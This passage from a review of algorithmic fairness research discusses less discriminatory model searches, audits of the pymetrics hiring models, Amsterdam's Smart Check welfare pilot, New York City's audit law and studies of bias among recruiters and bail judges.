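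The company therefore can't defend its impact ratio of 0.70 as mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem doesn't show that a better model is available, because the rule in its proof relies on knowing who would do well, and nobody could build that rule from application forms.

A company might also object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rule has a smaller gap at the same usefulness is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. However, with full information about the population, a program can efficiently get as close to the smallest possible gap as anyone likes, so the objection is weak if the standard ignores tiny improvements. The proof doesn't extend to learning such a rule from a limited sample.

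Third, Laufer and colleagues argue that measurements alone can't show whether one model is better than another. For example, a rule that selects exactly the people who did well in the company's old files, plus everyone who has applied since, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new data, but it is useless. On their definition, an alternative must therefore be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap.

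Models of the same type, such as two decision trees of similar size, can usually be compared by measuring both on representative data. A simple model and a complex one are harder to compare, because the complex one is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data. Laufer and colleagues would use only data a company had before launch to judge whether it acted properly. Otherwise a critic could wait for the results, pick whichever rejected model would have done better, and blame the company for not choosing it. The later data should also count in deciding which model to use from now on.

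Researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American advocacy group, want companies to search more widely. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing different types of model first, because this takes fewer resources than fine-tuning many versions of one type. They also report that an earlier Alliance project reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13%, with no loss of accuracy, by changing how mortgage models were trained. Comparing types may reveal larger differences in fairness, but Laufer and colleagues consider this comparison the least conclusive.

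### The luckiest of 20 models

Picking the lowest of many measured gaps creates an error of its own. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and the developer measures each gap with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured gap will average

5 − 1.87 × 2 ≈ 1.3 points.

The chosen model is no fairer than the other 19. Its gap was small in the first test by chance, so if the developer tests it on fresh sets of applicants, the measured gap will average 5 points. A single fresh test could also understate the gap by chance, but with a true gap of 5 points, the probability of measuring 1.3 points or less is only about 3%.

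If the models' true gaps differ, choosing the model with the lowest measured gap helps, but by less than the first test suggests. In the last two rows of this table, the true gaps average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| True gaps | Standard deviation of the measurement | Lowest measured gap, on average | Chosen model's gap on a fresh set, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 points | 2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
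| Vary around 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Vary around 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

In the second row, the search appears to reduce the gap by 4.2 points but actually reduces it by 0.8. Halving the measurement error, which takes about four times as many applicants, makes the search more effective and the first test less misleading. These figures assume that the 20 measurement errors are independent, but developers usually test all their models on the same applicants, which makes the errors more alike and the lowest measured gap less extreme.

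A fresh data set gives an unbiased estimate only once. If the developer sees the result and switches to the runner-up model, that data set has become part of the selection, and the developer needs another fresh one to check the runner-up.

Laufer and colleagues ran a search of this kind with separate data for training, choosing a model and final testing. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They drew up to 100 versions at random, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second dataset, and tested it on the third. They repeated this 2,000 times. The table compares the results for census data on income with the average of the models searched.

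| Model | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness | Chosen model also had the smallest gap in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The search therefore found real improvements in the census data, and two of them did not reduce usefulness. On a much smaller dataset of German loan applicants, where the gap was already small, no reduction was significant. The search also picked the model with the smallest final gap less than 2% of the time, about as often as a random pick from 100 models would. Some scholars have suggested penalizing companies that considered and rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory. These results are a good argument against that,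 because a company that searches honestly will often reject such a model.

Every model in a search may also share the same limitation. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a partly artificial version of the health-care data in which cost had been a biased label. They trained models to predict chronic illness instead and simulated a program with places for only some of 1,000 patients. Equally good models gave a patient the same outcome about 95% of the time. Even in the least discriminatory selection from these models, the Black patients chosen had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the White patients chosen, which suggests that Black patients still had to be sicker to get a place. Depending on how the researchers generated the models, 10% to 30% of the patients who qualified did not get a place from any of them.

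Jain and colleagues point out that an enormous number of other selections would have included just as many qualified patients, and that the ratio could have been as low as about 0.9. But finding a selection with that ratio required knowing who would be ill. The more practical finding is that hospitals or employers may all turn down the same people even if each chooses a different good model.

### Whether the fairest model stays fair elsewhere

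A fresh test set from the same hospital or employer corrects for luck, but it can't show how a model will behave at other sites. The main early evidence on other sites comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere.

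Fairness carried over much less reliably. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait, such as age or race. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. Separately, a model trained in California to recognize healthy X-rays had almost no gap between the sexes there. Its rate of wrongly declaring ill patients healthy was higher in Boston than in California, by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a significant gap.

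Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the original hospital's data. They applied each rule in 42 settings and compared the chosen model with the one that was fairest at the new site. Picking the model whose internal calculations contained the least information about a patient's group worked better than picking the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

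*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) challenges the reasoning behind that rule. It proves that if a model's internal calculations contain no information about group membership, the model must select the same share of each group. When the groups have different disease rates, this makes errors unavoidable. If 50% of one group and 30% of another are ill, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. In one test on Dutch census data, removing group information cut the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 1, but widened the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71.

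The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues chose among models that contained varying amounts of group information, while Parikh and colleagues removed nearly all of it and did not test their models at a new site. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known removal methods leave much of the information in place, and they suspect that earlier successes depended on this incomplete removal. A developer might therefore prefer a model with less group information when other results are similar, but should not try to remove all of it.

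Parikh and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, under which a model's internal calculations need to look alike across groups only among people with the same true outcome. They prove that a model meeting this requirement will still meet it if disease becomes more common in one group, provided that sick and healthy people in each group otherwise look the same as before. This is one of the few fairness guarantees that hold after a shift in the data, though it holds only for this kind of shift. Enforcing the requirement is unreliable. Doing so reduced the gap in error rates from 5 points to 3 on the Dutch data, but raised it from 20 to 28 on a dataset about crime.

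Some of the gap may come from the threshold, which choosing another model would not change. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models based on 13 publicly available image-processing networks. At each of the two hospitals that had recorded patients' race, none of the 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients significantly better for one race than for another. The differences in error rates arose when every group had to meet the same threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model.

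Error rates can change at a new site even if the model remains equally reliable. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) sets out conditions under which a model's predictions stay valid while its average performance changes. For instance, suppose the delivery company uses the same model at a new branch, where a gap in someone's work history means what it did before, but 80 of every 100 female applicants have one instead of 65. A score of 0.2 still means a 20% chance of doing well. Of every 100 women, the company now interviews the 20 without a gap, of whom 16 would do well, and rejects the 80 with one, of whom another 16 would do well. The model's false negative rate for women has risen from 32% to 50%.

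### Averaging, abstaining and asking a person

One remedy for arbitrary decisions is to average the scores of many models, so that no single random seed determines the outcome. This takes more computing power and makes decisions harder to explain, because the explanation given to a rejected applicant would have to cover dozens of models instead of one. It can also hide uncertainty. If a company follows the majority of 50 models, an applicant approved by 26 gets the same answer as one approved by all 50.

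Another remedy is to decide only when the models agree. In the example, models A and B agree on 80 people and are right about 70 of them. The error rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the other 20 people get no decision. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with groups of two, five and ten models. Decisions became more accurate and, in most cases, more consistent from one group of models to another. With breast ultrasounds, however, two of the four designs became less consistent for some or all group sizes. On chest X-rays, the models still agreed on many wrong diagnoses, which this method can't catch.

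The undecided cases can go to a person, but there may be many of them. If the Catalan prisons required all 78 scoring sheets to agree, staff would decide about 30% of cases, or roughly 560 of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Most would be close to the threshold, where the information in the file is least decisive. Members of small groups would probably wait for a human decision more often, since models' predictions about them vary more. The reviewers might also follow whichever score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this possibility in college admissions with two equally accurate models.

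Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 sheets produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with their ordinary scoring sheets, this reduced the false positive rate in the 2019 data from 43% to 28% and raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. About 290 of every 1,000 people released reoffended, so for every 1,000 the policy would wrongly label about 108 fewer people as likely to reoffend and miss about 41 more who did. Raising the threshold on a single sheet would also reduce false positives and increase false negatives, but the policy has the advantage that nobody is labeled high-risk if any of the 78 sheets would not label them that way. It suits punishments better than benefits, because a patient who needs extra care would be worse off with the lowest score.

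When places are limited, an organization can also use a partial lottery. Jain and colleagues simulated one that gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and drew the rest at random from the next-highest group, which had two candidates for each remaining place. When 32% of patients qualified and the program had room for 25%, 86.9% of places went to qualified patients, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% without a lottery. When 55% qualified and there was room for 50%, the lottery lowered the share more, from just over 90% to 88.5%.

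## Records from deployed systems and compulsory audits

Few companies let outsiders study the decisions their systems make about real people. One exception is pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants for large employers. It chose its training data, compared alternative models and tested them for adverse impact. Outside researchers audited its testing process in 2020, and another group later studied its recommendations on about four million applications.

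### An audit of the testing process

Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics followed these steps:

1. It had at least 50 of the employer's successful employees in that job play the games.
2. It trained a model to tell their play apart from that of other people in its database.
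3. It tried different combinations of game measurements, looking for a version that predicted well with little bias.
4. It tested the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex.
5. It deployed the best-performing model that passed, or none if they all failed.

A model passed if the least selected group's impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both score cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles.

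*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of this process. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, and they did not tell it in advance which tests they would run. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

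The auditors examined the company's code and the records of seven completed models. The company had picked five of these at random from recent work. The sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors focused mostly on the seventh, which came with its data.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code calculate the impact ratio correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
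| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No |
| Can a client get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated training data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Can an employee release an untested model? | The software doesn't prevent it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely |
| Does filling in missing game data distort the test? | Some groups had more missing data, but other ways of filling it in gave similar impact ratios |

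Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within stated limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or review the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on deployed models. They also could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

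That last gap matters because the impact ratio depends on the applicants as well as the model. Suppose a model selects 70% of cautious players and 30% of bold ones. If half the Black players and half the White players in the bias group are cautious, the model selects 50% of each and the ratio is 1. Now suppose 40% of the Black applicants for a particular job are cautious, compared with 70% of the White applicants. The model selects 46% of the Black applicants and 58% of the White ones, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

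### The same vendor's decisions about real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, covers 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company that supplied the data had no power to veto or edit the research. The researchers count a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They treat anything lower as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to read those the model had not recommended.

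Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing 52.5 by 58.3 gives an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The paper's tables give 0.84, apparently because it is an average of ratios calculated separately for each position. All the pooled ratios are above 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics itself.

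Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Positions analyzed | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of positions | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
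| White | 877 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

These figures include a correction for running hundreds of tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. Without the correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. The 25.9% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives it as a share of applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one such position.

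If the models had recommended Black applicants at these positions at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward. This is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points between Black and White applicants in the pooled data. The study also covered the combinations of race and sex that the 2020 audit had left out. Almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

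Pooling can hide gaps like these when they run in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of two jobs. For instance, 100 Black and 100 White applicants might apply for each job. If the models select 60% of the White applicants for each job, but 80% of the Black applicants for the first and 40% for the second, the pooled selection rate is 60% for both groups and the ratio is 1. The high selection rate for the first job doesn't help a Black applicant whom the model rejects for the second.

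Pooling can also create a gap that neither job has. Suppose job 1 selects 80% of each group and job 2 selects 40% of each. If 150 of the 200 White applicants apply for job 1, 150 of the 200 Black applicants apply for job 2, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 70% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.71. An auditor who has only the pooled figure can't tell whether any employer treated the groups differently.

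The study and the 2020 audit can both be right. The auditors confirmed that models were tested on the bias group, while the study measured outcomes for actual applicants. A difference between those populations could explain how models passed before release and then had adverse impact in use. Other possible explanations include custom changes for particular clients and models built before or after the audit. The data can't establish which explanation is right, but they show that a correctly performed test before release did not guarantee an impact ratio of 0.8 for each job.

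Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants, which limits the study's precision. Pymetrics had told the auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but employers decided whether the company asked those questions. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the people affected, because they had to leave out both applicants and whole positions. The missing data could still make an individual impact ratio too high or too low, depending on how the applicants without a stated race fared.

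The researchers also had no measure of job performance, so they can't tell how many rejected applicants would have done well, or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available. Other vendors use interviews or résumés instead of games, so the 10.6% may not apply to their products.

### When every application ends in rejection

The same data show how often pymetrics rejected someone for every position they applied to. Most people in the data (84%) applied only once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

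Some people would get only rejections by chance even if the decisions had nothing to do with one another. The models rejected about 41.8% of applications on average, so a rough estimate for independent decisions is

0.418⁴ ≈ 3% for four applications, and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02% for ten.

The paper makes a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, systemic rejection was more common than that calculation predicts.

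Part of the reason is that the decisions relied on some of the same information. Different employers used the same model in 42 cases, and pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days, so several rejections could come from one round of play. But some of the rejected applicants may also have been poor candidates for all the jobs they applied for. In an experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently, but the experimenters had made those applications equally attractive. Real applicants differ in quality, so even employers that don't share a model should tend to reject the same weak ones.

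Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. In the simulation, 495 models scored 939 applicants, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the researchers limited each person to models that had also scored people with overlapping applications, applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

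*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes that a shared algorithm excludes more people. It counts who gets a job instead of who passes the first screening. If two employers each hire one of three candidates, exactly one candidate is left without a job, whether or not the employers use the same ranking. The second employer can hire someone the first turned down, because the first employer's favorite is no longer available.

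Each candidate's chance of getting no job can also be the same. If both employers use one random ranking, candidate C comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible orders, a chance of one in three. If they use two separate random rankings, C gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

The effect on groups depends on the available algorithms. If every algorithm ranks all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm will certainly exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm does this, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but a mixture could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

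Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having a chance. Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, holds that people have a chance at a job only if a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that passing a screening can have some value of its own, for example as interview practice, but think it often has little if the person doesn't get the job.

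Their argument about totals is convincing, so the 4% figure is not evidence that a shared vendor increases unemployment. But if the same model ranks the same person last in every round of hiring, that person could stay unemployed longer even while the total stays the same. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking extended unemployment to worse health and fewer interviews.

### Amsterdam's adjusted model on live cases

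Like the vendor that produced the pymetrics data, Amsterdam tested its model before release, and it also measured errors during a live trial. The model, Smart Check, was meant to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes what happened in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, using test results that the city disclosed. Its joint investigation with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* appeared in June 2025.

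Smart Check used 15 inputs, which did not include sex or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then ask flagged applicants for bank statements or visit their homes, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city acknowledged that the labels depended partly on subjective judgment.

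The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The first model's results depend heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
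| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last, a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

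The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the last measure grew, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam listed its bias analysis as one of the new approach's advantages.

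From June to August 2023, the adjusted model screened all new applications, this time with real consequences. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original problem. The number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to find something as those started by caseworkers. In November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

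The threshold explains some of this, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among new applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised it. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold doesn't explain why the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants reversed. Chance may have contributed, since three months of applications include few people from some groups. The applicants may also have changed since the earlier test.

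The evidence has gaps. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and gave them only the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Because the model completely replaced caseworkers during the pilot, nobody knows whether the caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

Still, the pilot is good evidence against relying on one successful correction. The city found a real disparity and nearly removed it on the measure it chose, but the correction did not hold for the next group of applicants. The city could detect this failure because staff kept recording which flags were wrong.

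### New York City's compulsory audits

Amsterdam and pymetrics chose to open their systems to scrutiny, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year, post a summary online and notify applicants. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

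For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and compares those shares. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can use a tool whatever its ratio is.

The median can be misleading when an employer uses a different cut-off. Suppose 100 women and 100 men get scores, and 50 of each are above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.33.

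Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organizations, some of them vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, and 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

A missing report doesn't always mean that an employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is named after its finding that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

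A published audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Auditors may combine data from several employers and jobs, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The law allows an audit to use none of that employer's data. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example for vendors appears to merge all the data. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have reported ratios above 0.8 and missed the adverse impact at individual positions.

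The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores contain no information about how the tool treats women or men.

Missing information about race and sex is more common. Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked it for some applicants. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, its selection rate could be anywhere from

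s/(a + x) to (s + x)/(a + x).

If a tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group's rate is 60%, the reported impact ratio is 0.83. If another 40 applicants have no recorded group and all belong to this one, its true selection rate is between 36% and 64%, depending on how many of the 40 were selected, and the ratio is between 0.60 and 1.07.

About 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Where audits gave the number of people with missing information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all these people belonged to whichever group was being examined, which is unlikely. If they were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as the people whose group was known, the figure falls to 28%. Even then, a reported ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence of compliance with the four-fifths rule.

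The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies in New York, examined the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the agency. This made it hard for the city to rely on complaints to enforce the law, as it had planned.

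The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. An alert from another law firm, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general.

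The city has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them. It does not amend Local Law 144. Stricter enforcement of that law could lead more employers to post audits, but an employer could still comply with an audit that pools many jobs or measures scores against the median.

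## Studies of bias in human decision-makers and of how they are chosen

An auditor can give a model the same résumé twice under different names. A recruiter would notice the second copy, and a judge can't hear the same defendant again as if for the first time. Researchers who study bias in people therefore compare many different cases and rely on chance to even out the differences between them. They send fictitious applications to employers, and they study judges in courts that assign cases more or less at random.

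### Fictitious applications to 108 companies

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, describe the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications mentioned earlier. They chose up to 125 entry-level openings at each of 108 large companies, with each opening in a different county. They sent most openings eight applications, in pairs over several days. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers drew sex, age, schooling and work history at random, so these could differ within a pair but were similar on average for both races. They recorded whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

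Employers contacted 25.1% of the White applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after removing sampling error. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to misidentify only about one of them.

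Men and women got about the same number of contacts overall, but the gap between them varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some of the 108 companies favored men and others favored women, so an average over all of them would have hidden both kinds of bias. Pooling audits of different jobs can hide opposite gaps in the same way.

A company's racial gap tended to persist over time and across regions, so testing a company now helps predict how it will treat later applicants. Industry explained about half of the differences between companies. Gaps were much smaller at companies whose calls to applicants came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralized recruiting. This doesn't prove that centralizing would reduce bias elsewhere.

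Software may have produced some of the company responses that the experiment measured. But gaps varied little between the outside vendors that run companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues infer that screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between companies. The test ended at the first contact, so it could have missed bias in later interviews. It could also have missed bias against applicants with other levels of qualification.

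### Why a single recruiter is harder to test

The same arithmetic that limits audits of models explains why this experiment can identify companies but not individual recruiters. An opening with eight applications has four from each group. At an overall contact rate of 24%, the standard error of the gap at that opening is

√(2 × 0.24 × 0.76/4) ≈ 0.30

or 30 percentage points. With 500 applications per group, about what a company received in total, it is 2.7 points. (Both figures treat the applications as independent.) Even the company figure is larger than the average gap, so the companies that stand out are those with unusually large gaps. Measuring one recruiter as precisely would take about 1,000 applications to the same person, who would probably become suspicious or stop reading.

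A company's average is also a poor predictor of how any one of its recruiters will treat applicants. Kline and colleagues calculate that at least 7% of all the openings involved discrimination against Black names, as did at least 20% of those at the 23 companies they identified. If the overall share was exactly 7%, the gap at those openings would have averaged about 30 percentage points. A Black applicant may therefore meet an unbiased recruiter at one of the 23 companies and a biased one elsewhere.

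In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) examined how much can be learned about a single job from a few applications. An employer might get two White and two Black applications and call back only the White applicants. There are six ways to choose two people out of four, so an employer who ignored race and called back two applicants would produce this pattern one time in six, which makes it weak evidence of discrimination on its own. But in data from an earlier experiment, the pattern occurred more often than chance would produce, and Kline and Walters estimated that at least 85% of the employers with this pattern were discriminating. Because that estimate depends partly on what other employers did, it is a good reason for a regulator to investigate an employer but a poor basis for concluding that a particular recruiter is biased.

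They also simulated an experiment with ten applications per job, in which 17% of employers discriminated. Out of 1,000 employers, a cautious regulator would flag about 12 of the 170 that discriminated and fewer than two of the 830 that did not.

### What random assignment reveals about bail judges

Judges decide enough cases to allow much larger samples, but researchers can't send them fictitious defendants, because bail hearings are face to face. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, instead used real cases from New York City, where the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black ones. Judges there are supposed to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The researchers asked how much of the gap would remain between defendants with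 the same potential for misconduct.

Selective labels make this difficult, since a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

Here is an invented example. Among group A's defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 15% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 17.5%. If that trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 20%, which is the group's average risk. Suppose the same method gives 40% for group B. One judge's records, per 100 defendants in each group, then look like this:

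| Group | Would commit misconduct | Of these, released | Would not | Of these, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| B | 40 | 22 (55%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |

The judge releases 80% of group A and 70% of group B, a gap of 10 points. Among defendants who would behave the same way, the gap is 5 points, and the other 5 points come from the difference in risk between the groups. The numbers of released defendants come from the judge's records, and only the group totals depend on the extrapolation.

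Arnold and colleagues estimate, at their most conservative, that 4.2 points of New York's 6.8-point gap were unwarranted in this sense and that 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. The unwarranted gap was larger for stricter judges and those with fewer Black defendants, and smaller for newly appointed judges.

This method catches discrimination through proxies, which a test with matched cases misses because it holds the proxies fixed. Comparing only defendants with similar criminal histories and charges shrank the unwarranted gap from 4.2 points to 3.5, so making that adjustment understates the problem. But no judge releases everyone, so the estimates of average risk depend on the trend continuing beyond the observed release rates. The measure of misconduct also includes arrests, which depend partly on how heavily the police patrol a neighborhood. Arnold and colleagues take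 such earlier differences as given and measure only what the judges add.

A simulation also tested whether a court could act on these measurements. In the simulation, setting race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced the average unwarranted gap by 36%, and setting them for all judges nearly eliminated it. The estimates are therefore precise enough to be useful, but no court tried the quotas.

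### Similar cases before different judges

Judges who treat both races alike may still decide differently from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, most of them by 21 magistrates. Each magistrate chose between a personal bond, which releases a defendant without a cash payment, and a secured bond, which requires one. They granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

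For each magistrate, the researchers generated up to about 1,200 small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions about equally well. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24. For about 18% of the decisions, every tree in the magistrate's set was wrong. The researchers read the records for 100 of these decisions and found an explanation for each. Some forms contained errors, including one on which the magistrate had ticked two incompatible kinds of bond. In other cases the magistrate knew something that was missing from the data, such as charges in another county or how violent an assault had been.

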